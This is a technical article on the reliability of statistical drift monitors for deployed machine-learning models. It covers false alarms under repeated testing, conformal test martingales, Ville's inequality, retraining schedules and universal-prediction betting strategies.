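# Reliability of statistical drift monitors for deployed models under distribution shift

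## What a drift monitor does and how its reliability is measured

A drift monitor is a rule that reads a stream of data from a machine-learning model in use and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm because the distribution of the data seems to have changed. Developers fit such a model to past examples and estimate its accuracy on further examples from the same source. The estimate applies to new cases only while they come from the same distribution, and that distribution often changes, as when a hospital buys new scanners, a market admits new sellers, or a disease spreads. The model keeps issuing predictions in the same format, so the people who rely on it may not notice the change until its mistakes have done harm. A monitor is meant to warn them earlier. How far they can trust an alarm, or the absence of one, depends partly on mathematics and partly on their data.

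Monitoring practice lags behind the need. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists drift detection among the unsolved problems, along with missing reference answers and the lack of settled baselines and thresholds. The report, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is based on three workshops and 87 papers. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

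### What a monitor watches

Suppose a model uses a patient's age, temperature and symptoms to estimate the probability that the patient has influenza. A monitor can track the model's inputs, outputs or errors. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, and the output reduces many inputs to the one number that bears on the decision. Tracking errors requires labels, the true answers, which in this case come from laboratory results that may arrive days later or not at all. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and practitioner writing, divides the techniques for one common type of drift into those based on error rates and those based on data distributions. When labels are missing, practitioners use the model's own uncertainty or auxiliary models.

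Errors are closest to what the user cares about, but an error count misses some problems, such as a model becoming overconfident while its accuracy stays the same. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) therefore monitors calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

A drift monitor consists of a statistic, a reference and an alarm rule. The statistic is a number computed from the data, such as the average error over the last thousand cases. It is compared with the reference, which can be the training data, a stable period after launch, or earlier data from the same stream. The alarm rule, usually a threshold, determines whether the difference is large enough to raise an alarm. Dolin and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis formally states that nothing has changed, and the monitor rejects it when a statistic computed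 from one sample taken before deployment and another taken after it exceeds a critical value. Each part can fail on its own. A statistic that tracks the average age will miss a change in which the very young and the very old both become more common, and a reference sample collected in July may set off alarms every January.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label Y given the inputs, stays the same. For example, if the clinic begins to serve a retirement home, its patients are older, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have influenza as before. In a label shift, the distribution of Y changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. More patients have influenza in winter, but its symptoms are the same. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes. If a new strain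 causes little fever, a patient with a cough and a normal temperature used to be unlikely to have influenza but now often has it.

These categories can overlap. Suppose that 80% of influenza patients and 10% of all others have a fever. When 5% of patients have influenza, the probability that a feverish patient has it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. When 30% of patients have influenza, that probability rises to about 77%, so a pure label shift has changed P(Y | X) substantially. Dolin and colleagues define concept drift more narrowly, requiring the distribution of the inputs to stay fixed, but they acknowledge that real data often violate this condition. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, do not use the categories in their method. They point out that the prevalence of a disease and its symptoms may well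 change together in an epidemic, which violates the assumptions behind both covariate shift and label shift.

### Harmful and benign shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead ask whether a shift is harmful, meaning that it raises the model's risk by more than a tolerance the user has fixed in advance. Risk is the model's expected loss, for example its error rate. Any other shift is benign, even if the data look very different.

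In one example, the data has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1, and their centres are four units apart. The share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%, but the best classifier for the old mixture errs on only about 3% of the new data, compared with about 2% of the old. In a second example, the centres are only two units apart and class 1 makes up 25% of the old data. The best classifier for that mixture misclassifies about 33% of class 1 and 6% of class 0. Its overall error starts at about 13%, rises linearly as class 1 becomes more common, and falls if class 1 becomes rarer. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the shift becomes harmful once the share of class 1 passes roughly 44%.

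Whether an alarm is false therefore depends on the monitor's null hypothesis. Suppose the share of class 1 in the second example rises to 35%. An alarm is correct if the null hypothesis is "the distribution is the same", but false if it is "the risk has not risen by more than five points". Published false-alarm figures are comparable only when they refer to the same null hypothesis, and often they do not.

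### The measures of reliability

Let T be the time of the first alarm, with T infinite if there is none. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm (T is finite) when the null hypothesis is true. The average run length is the expected value of T when nothing changes. The aim in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) is to find the procedure that detects a change soonest among those whose average run length is at least a chosen number.

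If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is below 1, there is a positive chance that T, the time to the first false alarm, is infinite, so the average run length is infinite too. A monitor with a finite average run length, however long, is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually. That may be acceptable where an alarm takes up half an hour of an engineer's time, but much less so where it takes a diagnostic tool out of service.

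A monitor's sensitivity is measured by its detection delay and the share of changes it detects. Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. It varies with the size of the change and the data before it, so researchers report either an average over many runs or a worst case over all possible histories. The share of changes detected is the proportion that lead to an alarm within the evaluation period. Delay means little without this share, because an average delay normally includes only the runs that ended in a detection. In one of Farran's experiments, a popular detector at its default settings had a mean delay of one observation, but that mean covered only 0.4% of the runs. In all the others, the detector had raised an alarm before the change.

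Studies also differ in how they count alarms. Farran stops each run at the first alarm, so a run with an early false alarm cannot count as a detection. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulates a monitor that runs once a day and scores it by the fraction of days in the drift period on which it raises an alarm. A monitor that raises one prompt alarm and then no more scores badly on this measure, even though it would have warned its user in time.

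### Why repeated testing is the first problem

A standard statistical test with a 5% error rate raises a false alarm in 5% of cases when someone runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Monitoring means running it again and again. If the test runs once a day on independent data and nothing ever changes, the chance of getting through 30 days without an alarm is 0.95^30, about 21%. The chance of at least one false alarm is

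1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79.

A monitor that tests once a day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has an average run length of 1/0.05, or 20 days, when there is no drift. About 30% of such monitors will raise a false alarm within the first week, and the chance of going a year without one is less than one in a hundred million. Monitoring several quantities increases the false alarm rate. Separate daily tests on 14 inputs would give at least one false alarm on 51% of days if the inputs were independent.

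The 79% figure is calculated for an ideal test, and real tests can raise false alarms more or less often than their nominal rate. In Singh's simulation of 30 days without drift, one standard test raised an alarm on 0.4 days or fewer on average, while a true 5% rate would have given 1.5.

Many monitors recompute their statistic each day on all the data seen so far, rather than on fresh data alone. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the simple formula no longer applies, but repeated testing still raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of up to 1,000 coin tosses and used the usual normal approximation to compute a lower bound on the probability of heads that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound had the intended error rate when they checked it once at a fixed sample size. When they checked it repeatedly as the tosses came in, the proportion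 of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

The obvious remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests. For 30 daily tests and a total of 5%, each test is allowed 0.17%. A monitor without a planned end has to spread the same 5% over infinitely many tests, for instance by giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². The thirtieth test is then allowed about 0.003%, and later tests even less, so only very strong evidence can trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found such corrected bounds clearly looser than anytime-valid bounds, which are designed to hold at all times simultaneously. The correction keeps the total error within the limit but makes missed or late detections more likely, partly because it does not account for how much the successive tests have in common.

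### Detectors in common use

Several detectors appear again and again in software libraries and in the experiments that test them. Three of these compare a batch of new data with a reference sample:

- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes one variable at a time and measures the largest gap between its cumulative distribution in the reference sample and in the new batch.
- The population stability index, widespread in credit scoring, sorts a variable into bins and adds up, over the bins, the change in each bin's share times the logarithm of the ratio of new share to old; the customary alarm threshold is 0.2.
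- Maximum mean discrepancy uses a similarity function, the kernel, to measure the distance between two samples, and can handle many variables together.

The others read a stream one value at a time, most often the model's errors:

- ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced, keeps a window of recent values and drops the older part when its mean differs too much from that of the newer part.
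- DDM, the method of Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, remembers the lowest level the running error rate has reached, gives a warning when the rate climbs about two standard deviations above it, and declares drift at three.
- The Page-Hinkley test, which scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley* traces to work on industrial inspection from 1954, raises an alarm when the observed mean rises past a set threshold.

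Being designed for streams does not exempt any of these rules from the problem of repeated testing. DDM's threshold of three standard deviations corresponds to a confidence level for a single test, yet DDM tests after every example. ADWIN has a proven bound on false alarms, but Farran notes that the bound covers one window at a time, and the number of implicit tests grows with the stream.

### Four kinds of evidence

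Only a proof can bound the chance that a monitor *ever* raises a false alarm. The bound holds for every stream that satisfies the proof's assumptions, including unseen ones, but the proof doesn't establish whether a given stream satisfies them. Farran proves such a bound for values drawn independently from one distribution, and acknowledges that false alarms may be more frequent on a stream whose values drift even in normal operation.

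In a controlled experiment, the researcher introduces the change and so knows which alarms are false and how late the true ones come. *What Changed?* (2026), for instance, uses artificial streams of 20,000 observations with a change at the 10,000th, and stationary streams for comparison. Such an experiment can show that a monitor fails under conditions its designers did not consider. However, its results apply only to the chosen streams and their length. A monitor that raises no alarm in 2,500 observations may still raise a false one at the 50,000th. A small number of runs also leaves the false alarm rate uncertain. Zero false alarms in ten independent runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 26%.

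A replay feeds recorded data through the monitor in their original order. Recorded data contain seasons, trends and dependence that artificial streams usually lack, but nobody can be sure where the true changes lie. Gama and colleagues ran DDM on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market and wrote that they did not know when drift occurred, or whether it did. They could still measure whether acting on the alarms helped. A decision tree trained only on the data since the last detected change was wrong on 10.4% of the final day's cases, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on the whole record. This is good evidence that discarding old data is useful in this market, but the false-alarm rate remains unknown.

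Field observation follows a monitor in a working system, where labels come late or never and people have to decide what to do about an alarm. It can show how many alarms staff receive, how many they investigate, and what they find. Changes that the monitor misses tend to go unrecorded unless somebody discovers them another way. Once engineers respond to an alarm by retraining the model, nobody can observe how the old one would have performed. Rao and colleagues report that a workshop participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring, but they do not answer the question.

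## Proofs that bound false alarms, and what they assume

An ordinary statistical test, repeated every day, will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. The proofs that bound false alarms instead treat monitoring as a fair betting game. A gambler who plays such a game forever will probably never multiply her money twentyfold, no matter how often she counts it.

### Testing by betting

A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Before each observation she chooses a payoff for every value the observation could take. No payoff may be negative, and the average payoff under the null hypothesis must be 1. She stakes all her wealth each time, so her new wealth is her old wealth times the payoff for the value observed.

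Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model errs on 10% of cases, independently. A bet that multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2 after an error and by 8/9 after a correct answer is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the error rate has risen to 20%, her wealth grows in the long run by about 4.5% per observation and passes 20 times its starting value after about 70 observations. If the rate is still 10%, her wealth shrinks by about 3.6% per observation. The two multipliers are the likelihood ratios 0.2/0.1 and 0.8/0.9. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that no other bet has a higher expected logarithm of wealth when the alternative, here a 20% error rate, is true.

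Ville's inequality limits how often a bettor gets rich by luck. If the null hypothesis is true,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A monitor that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, and a threshold of 100 lowers the bound to 1%. The bound holds no matter how many times the monitor checks the data. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates it with a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most one half.

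The proof has the bettor stop playing as soon as her wealth reaches c = 1/α. While she plays, each bet is fair, so her expected wealth after the next observation equals her present wealth. After she stops, her wealth doesn't change, so her expected wealth after n observations is still 1. If she has reached c by then, she holds at least c, and otherwise she holds at least 0. So 1 is at least c times the probability that she has reached c, and that probability is at most 1/c = α. The bound is the same for every n, so it also covers an endless stream.

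Statisticians call the bettor's wealth a test martingale. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) traces the idea to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. When the null hypothesis allows many distributions, the bettor can play a separate game against each and report only her lowest wealth across these games. This minimum is an e-process. Whichever of these distributions is true, the minimum never exceeds her wealth in the game against it, so its expected value is at most 1 whenever she stops, and the threshold 1/α gives the same bound on false alarms.

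### From scores to wealth

The odds in the example were fair because the null hypothesis specified a number, 10%. A drift monitor's null hypothesis is usually just that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Since it doesn't specify that distribution, nobody can calculate fair odds on the next observation itself. A conformal test martingale instead bets on the observation's rank, for which fair odds are easy to calculate.

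The first ingredient is a score that measures how strange an observation looks, such as the absolute error of a fixed model. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, notes that such a score can be built from any conventional learning algorithm. For handwritten digits, he scores each image by dividing its distance to the nearest image with the same label by its distance to the nearest image with a different label.

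The conformal p-value is the randomised rank of the newest score among all n scores so far:

p_n = (number of larger scores + θ_n × number of equal scores) / n.

The newest score counts as equal to itself, and θ_n is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the newest of 100 scores is the second largest and there are no ties, p_n lies between 0.01 and 0.02.

Under exchangeability, every ordering of the n observations is equally probable, so the newest score is equally likely to hold any rank. The random number θ_n spreads p_n evenly within the interval for that rank, which makes p_n uniform between 0 and 1. Knowing the later p-values doesn't change this distribution. They depend on the first n observations only as an unordered collection, because the order of earlier scores doesn't affect a later score's rank among them. Given the collection, every order is still equally probable, so p_n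 is still uniform. This holds for every n, so the p-values are independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this result to a 2002 paper by Vovk.

The bettor chooses a betting function f, which must be nonnegative and average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Her wealth is the running product f(p_1) × f(p_2) × … × f(p_n). One choice is f(p) = 0.5 p^(−0.5), which is large for small p-values, and these indicate unusually strange observations. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 0.5/0.1 = 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. Two p-values of 0.01 at the start raise wealth to 25, above the threshold of 20. If a p-value of 0.64 comes first, wealth drops to 0.625, and the same two p-values then raise it only to 15.6.

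When nothing changes, this bet typically loses about 18% of the bettor's wealth per observation. Average wealth stays at 1 only because it grows enormously in a few very rare streams. After 100 observations without a change, the bettor typically has about 4 × 10^(−9) left and would need 14 p-values of 0.01 in a row to raise an alarm.

The bet belongs to the family κ p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1, and an average over κ is also a fair bet. Vovk shows that the bet with the highest expected logarithm is the density that the p-values actually follow. The bettor does not know this density but can estimate it from past p-values, and universal prediction methods offer guarantees for such estimates. In one of Vovk's tests, a martingale that adapted its bets reached 4.71 × 10^18 on 9,298 handwritten digits in their recorded order. It ended at 0.0142 on the same digits in random order, which makes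 them exchangeable.

A change also alters the reference. Each new observation joins the scores that later ones are ranked against, so data from the new distribution gradually stop looking unusual. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) bounds this effect by comparing the ℓ-th new p-value after T old observations with the value it would have if the old distribution were known exactly. The two differ by at most ℓ/(T + ℓ), plus the error in estimating the old distribution from T observations. With 1,000 old observations and 250 new ones, the first term is 0.2. A martingale that hasn't raised an alarm soon after a change may therefore never do so.

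### Why the bettor must not look at the data

It seems wasteful to reduce each observation to a rank, but a bettor who uses the full data cannot win. Consider a stream of coin tosses. After any history, she chooses a payoff a for heads and b for tails. Independent tosses of any coin are exchangeable, so the bet has to be fair whatever the probability q of heads:

q × a + (1 − q) × b = 1 for every q between 0 and 1.

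Only a = b = 1 satisfies this, so the bettor's wealth never changes. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove a stronger result for binary data. Even if the bettor accepts bets that lose money on average, her wealth never exceeds 1 on any sequence, so the test has no power against any alternative.

This result does not apply to ranks because a p-value has the same uniform distribution under every exchangeable stream, but only for someone who has not seen the raw scores. Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the first one is 0.9. The second will be lower with probability 90%, which puts its p-value in the upper half. A bettor who knows this can bet on the upper half at even odds and expect to turn 1 into 1.8, although the distribution of scores has not changed. A bettor who knows only the first p-value, which is pure noise, has no such advantage.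 Vovk (2023), in *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing*, calls this loss of information "forgetting" and gives a similar example with Gaussian data.

The bets may depend on earlier p-values but not on earlier raw data, so the proof no longer applies if an engineer studies the scores and then changes the betting function. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the e-process guarantee of a conformal martingale covers only stopping rules based on the p-values. If someone stops because of something in the raw data, the expected wealth at that moment may exceed 1, so the wealth is no longer a sound measure of evidence. The bound on false alarms still holds, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that wealth ever reaches the threshold, regardless of when someone stops.

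An e-process can use the full data. For binary streams, Ramdas and colleagues calculate the probability of the data under a mixture of Markov chains, in which each value may depend on the previous one. They divide this by the highest probability the data could have if the values were independent and all had the same probability of being 1. This ratio passed 10^20 on a simulated stream in which the probability of a 1 rose from 0.1 to 0.4 after 5,000 values. Vovk argues that the method can test exchangeability only in toy situations. The published construction covers binary data and extends to data with any finite set of possible values, whereas a conformal score can take images or patient records as input.

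### The assumptions and where the proof uses them

| Assumption | Step that needs it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The observations are exchangeable | The newest score is equally likely to hold any rank | Traffic differs between day and night |
| The scoring rule treats all n observations symmetrically | The scores inherit exchangeability from the data | The rule compares each observation only with earlier ones |
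| Random numbers break ties | The p-value is exactly uniform | The score is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise |
| The bettor fixes each bet beforehand, using only earlier p-values | The expected payoff of the next bet is 1 | An engineer adjusts the bet after seeing the new score |

Exchangeability is the most demanding of these assumptions, since it is the only one that concerns the world rather than the software. A stream can violate it for reasons unrelated to the model's quality, and the alarm is then correct but useless. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches. This hides order effects within a batch, such as those from the time of day, but not differences between batches.

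Another response is to weaken the null hypothesis. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) assumes only that observations with the same label are exchangeable, and adapts the p-values accordingly. A winter rise in influenza then no longer counts as a change if the symptoms stay the same. Exchangeability is one case of a broader assumption that certain transformations leave the distribution of the data unchanged. *Anytime-Valid Tests of Group Invariance through Conformal Prediction* (Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) builds conformal test martingales for other transformations, such as rotations.

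Careless tie-breaking can invalidate the bound. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases and the score is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the monitor sets every θ_n to 0, an error gets a p-value of exactly 0 because no score is larger. The payoff of the bet 0.5 p^(−0.5) is then infinite, so the first error raises an alarm. If the monitor sets every θ_n to 1, errors get p-values near 0.05 and correct answers get 1. The average payoff falls to about 0.59, so the bound holds but the monitor loses most of its power. Drawing each θ_n at random between 0 and 1 restores an average payoff of exactly 1.

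The tangent distance, a standard way to compare digit images, can give different results in the two directions. The nearest-neighbour score still treats all observations alike when it uses this distance, but Vovk's efficient implementation of the score is valid only for a symmetric distance. He therefore replaced the tangent distance with the average of its values in the two directions.

### Changes to the procedure that lose the proof

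Developers often rank each new score only among the most recent ones so that the reference follows the stream. With a sliding window, each p-value is still uniform under exchangeability, but consecutive p-values are no longer independent. In the extreme case, where the window holds only the previous score, a score that has just risen will fall next with probability 2/3 even when nothing has changed, and a bet on a fall at even odds returns 4/3 of the stake on average. Longer windows weaken this dependence but don't remove it. A bettor who does not exploit it may still raise few false alarms, but Ville's inequality no longer guarantees that.

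A fixed set of reference scores can cause false alarms even without drift. With 100 reference scores, the share of future scores above the reference median typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points, and this difference stays the same as more scores arrive. A bettor who has learned that the share is 55% grows their capital by 0.5% per observation, reaching 20 times the starting amount after about 600 observations. Vovk and colleagues avoid this by adding each new score to the reference set after ranking it.

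The proof also fails if the scores come from a model that is still learning. Suppose the model updates after every case and the monitor stores each error as it occurs. The early errors come from a poorly trained model and tend to be large, so later errors rank low among them and their p-values shift towards 1. A monitor that bets on high p-values then accumulates wealth because the model is improving, even if the data have not drifted. To keep the scores comparable, developers can freeze the scoring model or recompute all n scores at every step with a rule that treats the n observations alike. Recomputing the scores takes a lot of computation.

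A monitor for a frozen model needs reference data that the model was not trained on. With a nearest-neighbour score, for example, each training case is at distance zero from itself, so almost any new case looks strange by comparison. The Python library MAPIE therefore runs its martingales only on held-out data. In MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, two martingales ended at 0.0001 and 0.3 after a single simulated stream of 1,680 cases without a shift, far below the threshold of 20.

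Many monitors reset wealth to 1 after an alarm and continue. The first alarm comes before any reset, so its bound of α still holds. If it was a true alarm, the reference now mixes data from before and after the change. The stream as a whole is not exchangeable, so the proof does not cover the next alarm. If the developers retrain the model and restart the monitor with a fresh reference, the proof applies again, but each new start adds another chance of a false alarm. After 20 starts at 5% each, the bound on the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%.

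Resetting *before* an alarm, whenever wealth has fallen, is riskier still, because the bettor can start over any number of times and a false alarm will eventually occur. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a package that instead offers an e-process that mixes over possible start times and keeps the original bound.

### Deciding when to retrain

Vovk and colleagues use these ingredients to decide when to retrain a model. The developers first train the model they will deploy on all the training data. For monitoring, they split the same data at random into three folds. They train a second model on two of the folds, compute scores on the third, and run a conformal test martingale on the scored fold and then on the live stream. Repeating this for each fold gives three martingales.

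The score is the signed error, the true value minus the prediction, so the scheme needs labels. The betting rule, the Simple Jumper, divides the bettor's wealth among three accounts. One bets on small p-values with the function 1 − (p − 0.5), one bets on large p-values with 1 + (p − 0.5), and one doesn't bet. At each step the rule pools 1% of every account and divides it equally among them, which lets the bettor switch between bets. The bets are cautious enough that a single observation can multiply wealth by at most 1.5, so wealth needs at least 12 observations to rise from 1 to 100.

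The simplest policy is to retrain when any one of the three martingales reaches 100. Each has at most a 1% chance of doing so falsely, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 3%. The paper's main proposals wait until two of the three have reached 100. The expected number that ever do so falsely is at most 0.03, so the chance that at least two do is at most 1.5%. Both bounds hold however the three martingales depend on one another.

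This first stage loses its sensitivity over time. In simulations of a million observations without change, the median wealth of the Simple Jumper ended at 10^(−1720). Even if every later p-value were as extreme as possible, it would need almost 10,000 observations to recover. Vovk and colleagues therefore add a second stage that measures growth from later starting points, and they offer two versions of it:

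- The *fixed schedule* plans retraining after, say, a million observations and moves it forward only on strong evidence. Its second stage uses the CUSUM statistic, the largest factor by which wealth has grown since any earlier moment. With an alarm level of 400,000, 820 of 100,000 simulated streams without change raised a false alarm within the million. Requiring two alarms out of three again gives at most 1.5%, and both stages together at most 3%.
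- The *variable schedule* adds up the growth factors from all starting points, a sum known as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. It controls only the average run length. With a target of a million observations, a single statistic had a mean time to false alarm of 1.125 million in simulations, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000.

The 3% for the fixed schedule depends on both a theorem and a simulation. The simulation is more general than most because the p-values have the same distribution for any exchangeable data, but it covers only the planned million observations.

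One test of the martingales used a public dataset of wines, with models predicting a quality score from eleven chemical measurements. The models were trained on white wines, and the stream then switched to red. With random forests as the models, all three martingales climbed to around 10^70. When the stream continued with white wines instead, they fell below their starting values.

In a larger comparison with 1,000 repetitions, the delay at a threshold of 100 depended on the score. With a random forest, the median delay was 70 wines for the signed error and 222 for the absolute error. Red wines evidently shift the errors in one direction, and taking the absolute value removes that direction. The distance to the nearest training wine had the shortest median delay, 29 wines. This score does not use wine quality, so it needs no labels, but it would also raise an alarm at a covariate shift that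 does not make the predictions less accurate.

### Bets on variance and skewness

The Simple Jumper's betting functions are straight lines, so it profits only when the average p-value moves away from one half. Suppose a model's signed errors become larger in both directions. The p-values then crowd towards both 0 and 1, their average stays at one half, and the gains and losses of each account roughly cancel. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, replaces the straight lines with curves of the form 1 + ε P(p), where P is a shifted Legendre polynomial and ε one of five values between −0.5 and 0.5. The first three polynomials are

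- 2p − 1, which bets on the mean and reproduces the Simple Jumper;
- 6p² − 6p + 1, which bets on the variance;
- 20p³ − 30p² + 12p − 1, which bets on skewness.

Each polynomial averages zero over the interval from 0 to 1 and stays between −1 and 1, so every such bet is fair and nonnegative, and Ville's inequality applies unchanged. With ε = 0.5, the variance bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 when p is 0 or 1 and by 0.75 when p is one half. Hallberg Szabadváry simulated p-values with a mean of one half but nearly twice the variance of uniform ones. The straight-line martingale's wealth shrank, while the variance martingale's wealth grew exponentially.

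A bettor who does not know which kind of change to expect can multiply the curves together. But with five values of ε for each of four polynomials, she has to divide her wealth among 625 accounts, and after a change only a tiny share of the redistributed money reaches the right one. The *variational* version runs a separate jumper for each polynomial, which takes only 20 accounts, and combines their average positions into one bet. The proof still holds because the bettor knows these averages before the next p-value arrives.

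The extra bets lose capital when nothing changes. On the wine data in random order, the straight-line martingale ended at 10^(−8.4), and the variational version with three polynomials at 10^(−19.1). A *composite* version averages five martingales that redistribute capital at different speeds. One of the five effectively never bets and keeps its starting capital of 1, so the average cannot fall below 1/5. Hallberg Szabadváry presents this floor as a protection, but the capital behind it is not used for betting. To raise an alarm at 100, the other four martingales must still reach a total of 499 from whatever they have left.

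Adding the variance bet sped up detection modestly on the wine data. With the absolute error as the score, it cut the median delay from 86 wines to 83 at a threshold of 100, and from 165 to 141 at a threshold of a million. In Vovk and colleagues' comparison on the same wines, switching from the absolute to the signed error shortened the delay by about 150 wines.

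## How universal prediction helps detect an unknown change

The bettor who played against a 10% error rate knew that the rate would rise to 20%, and she chose her payoffs accordingly. People who monitor a deployed model rarely know the new rate in advance. Had the rate risen only to 14%, the same bets would have lost money, and she would probably never have raised an alarm. A universal predictor removes the need to guess the new rate. It forecasts nearly as well as the best forecaster in a class, even though nobody knows in advance which one is best. Information theorists developed universal predictors for data compression, and the forecasts convert directly into bets.

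### Forecasts, codes and bets

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to every possible value of the next observation. Her log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the value that occurs. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2.

To turn a forecast q into a bet against a null model p, she sets the payoff for each value x to q(x)/p(x). The average payoff under the null model is the sum of p(x) × q(x)/p(x), which is the sum of q(x), which is 1, so the bet is fair. A forecast of 20% errors against a null model of 10% gives the payoffs 2 and 8/9 from the earlier example. The conversion also works backwards, because any fair payoff times the null probability is a forecast. Her wealth is the product of these ratios, so

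ln(wealth) = total log-loss of the null model − total log-loss of the forecaster.

A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore does so once the forecaster has beaten the null model by ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, apply Ville's inequality to this difference to show that, if the null model is true, the chance that a forecaster ever beats it by ln(1/α) is at most α. They note that statisticians sometimes call this the "no-hypercompression inequality".

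The name "universal prediction" comes from coding theory. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) uses "prediction strategy" and "code" interchangeably, because every forecaster corresponds to a code whose length in bits equals the forecaster's total log-loss, rounded up. An alarm at 20 means the forecaster's code for the stream is about 4.3 bits shorter than the null model's.

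### Learning the new error rate

The simplest universal predictor divides its capital equally among N bettors, who each bet with their own share. The final total is at least what the richest bettor holds, so its logarithm is at most ln N below what she would have reached by starting with all the capital. This shortfall is called the regret, and with two bettors it is at most one bit. Koolen and de Rooij stress that such bounds hold for each individual sequence, with no assumption about how the data arise.

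Error rates form a continuum, so the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator spreads its capital over all rates θ between 0 and 1, with density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). The resulting forecast is easy to compute. After a correct predictions and b errors,

P(next prediction is an error) = (b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate of the error rate starts at 50% and reaches 20.3% after 20 errors in 100 cases. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) restates the known result that the estimator's regret against the best fixed rate is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits (½ ln n + ln 2 nats) on every sequence of n observations. A bettor using the estimator therefore keeps at least 1/(2√n) of the wealth of one who knew the best rate from the start, or about 1/63 after 1,000 observations.

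### From regret to delay

After a change from p to q, a bettor who knows q gains on average

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

nats of log-wealth per observation. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. For an error rate that rises from 10% to 20%, it is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9), or 0.0444 nats. After n observations her expected log-wealth is n times the divergence, and that of a universal predictor is lower by at most its regret. The alarm comes at ln(1/α), so

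delay ≈ (ln(1/α) + regret) / divergence.

With α = 0.05 and a monitor that starts at the change, the bettor who knows the new rate needs about 3.00/0.0444 = 67 observations. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator adds a regret of ½ ln n + ln 2, which depends on the number of observations n. Solving 0.0444 n = 3.00 + ½ ln n + ln 2 gives n ≈ 139.

These figures approximate the delay by the point at which average log-wealth, or a lower bound on it, reaches the threshold. Single runs vary widely, and even for the bettor who knows the new rate, the delay has a standard deviation of about 60 observations. The figure of 139 also assumes the worst-case regret. For a steady error rate of 20%, the average regret is about one nat lower, which lowers the estimate to around 115.

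| Error rate after a rise from 10% | Divergence (nats) | Delay if the new rate is known | Delay with Krichevsky-Trofimov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0021 | 1,425 | 3,709 |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 245 | 560 |
| 20% | 0.0444 | 67 | 139 |
| 40% | 0.3112 | 10 | 16 |

The divergence grows roughly with the square of the rise, so halving a small rise about quadruples the delay. Not knowing the new rate also lengthens the delay by a larger proportion when the change is small, because regret keeps accumulating during the longer wait.

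Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, determine how much a better betting strategy could save when a bettor divides their wealth between two bets before each observation. Neither bet may be favourable under the null hypothesis. In the running example, one bet pays 10 on an error and the other pays 10/9 on a correct answer. Staking 20% on the first and 80% on the second reproduces the payoffs 2 and 8/9. Here, the stakes set by Cover's universal portfolio, a well-known strategy from investment theory, are exactly the Krichevsky-Trofimov forecasts.

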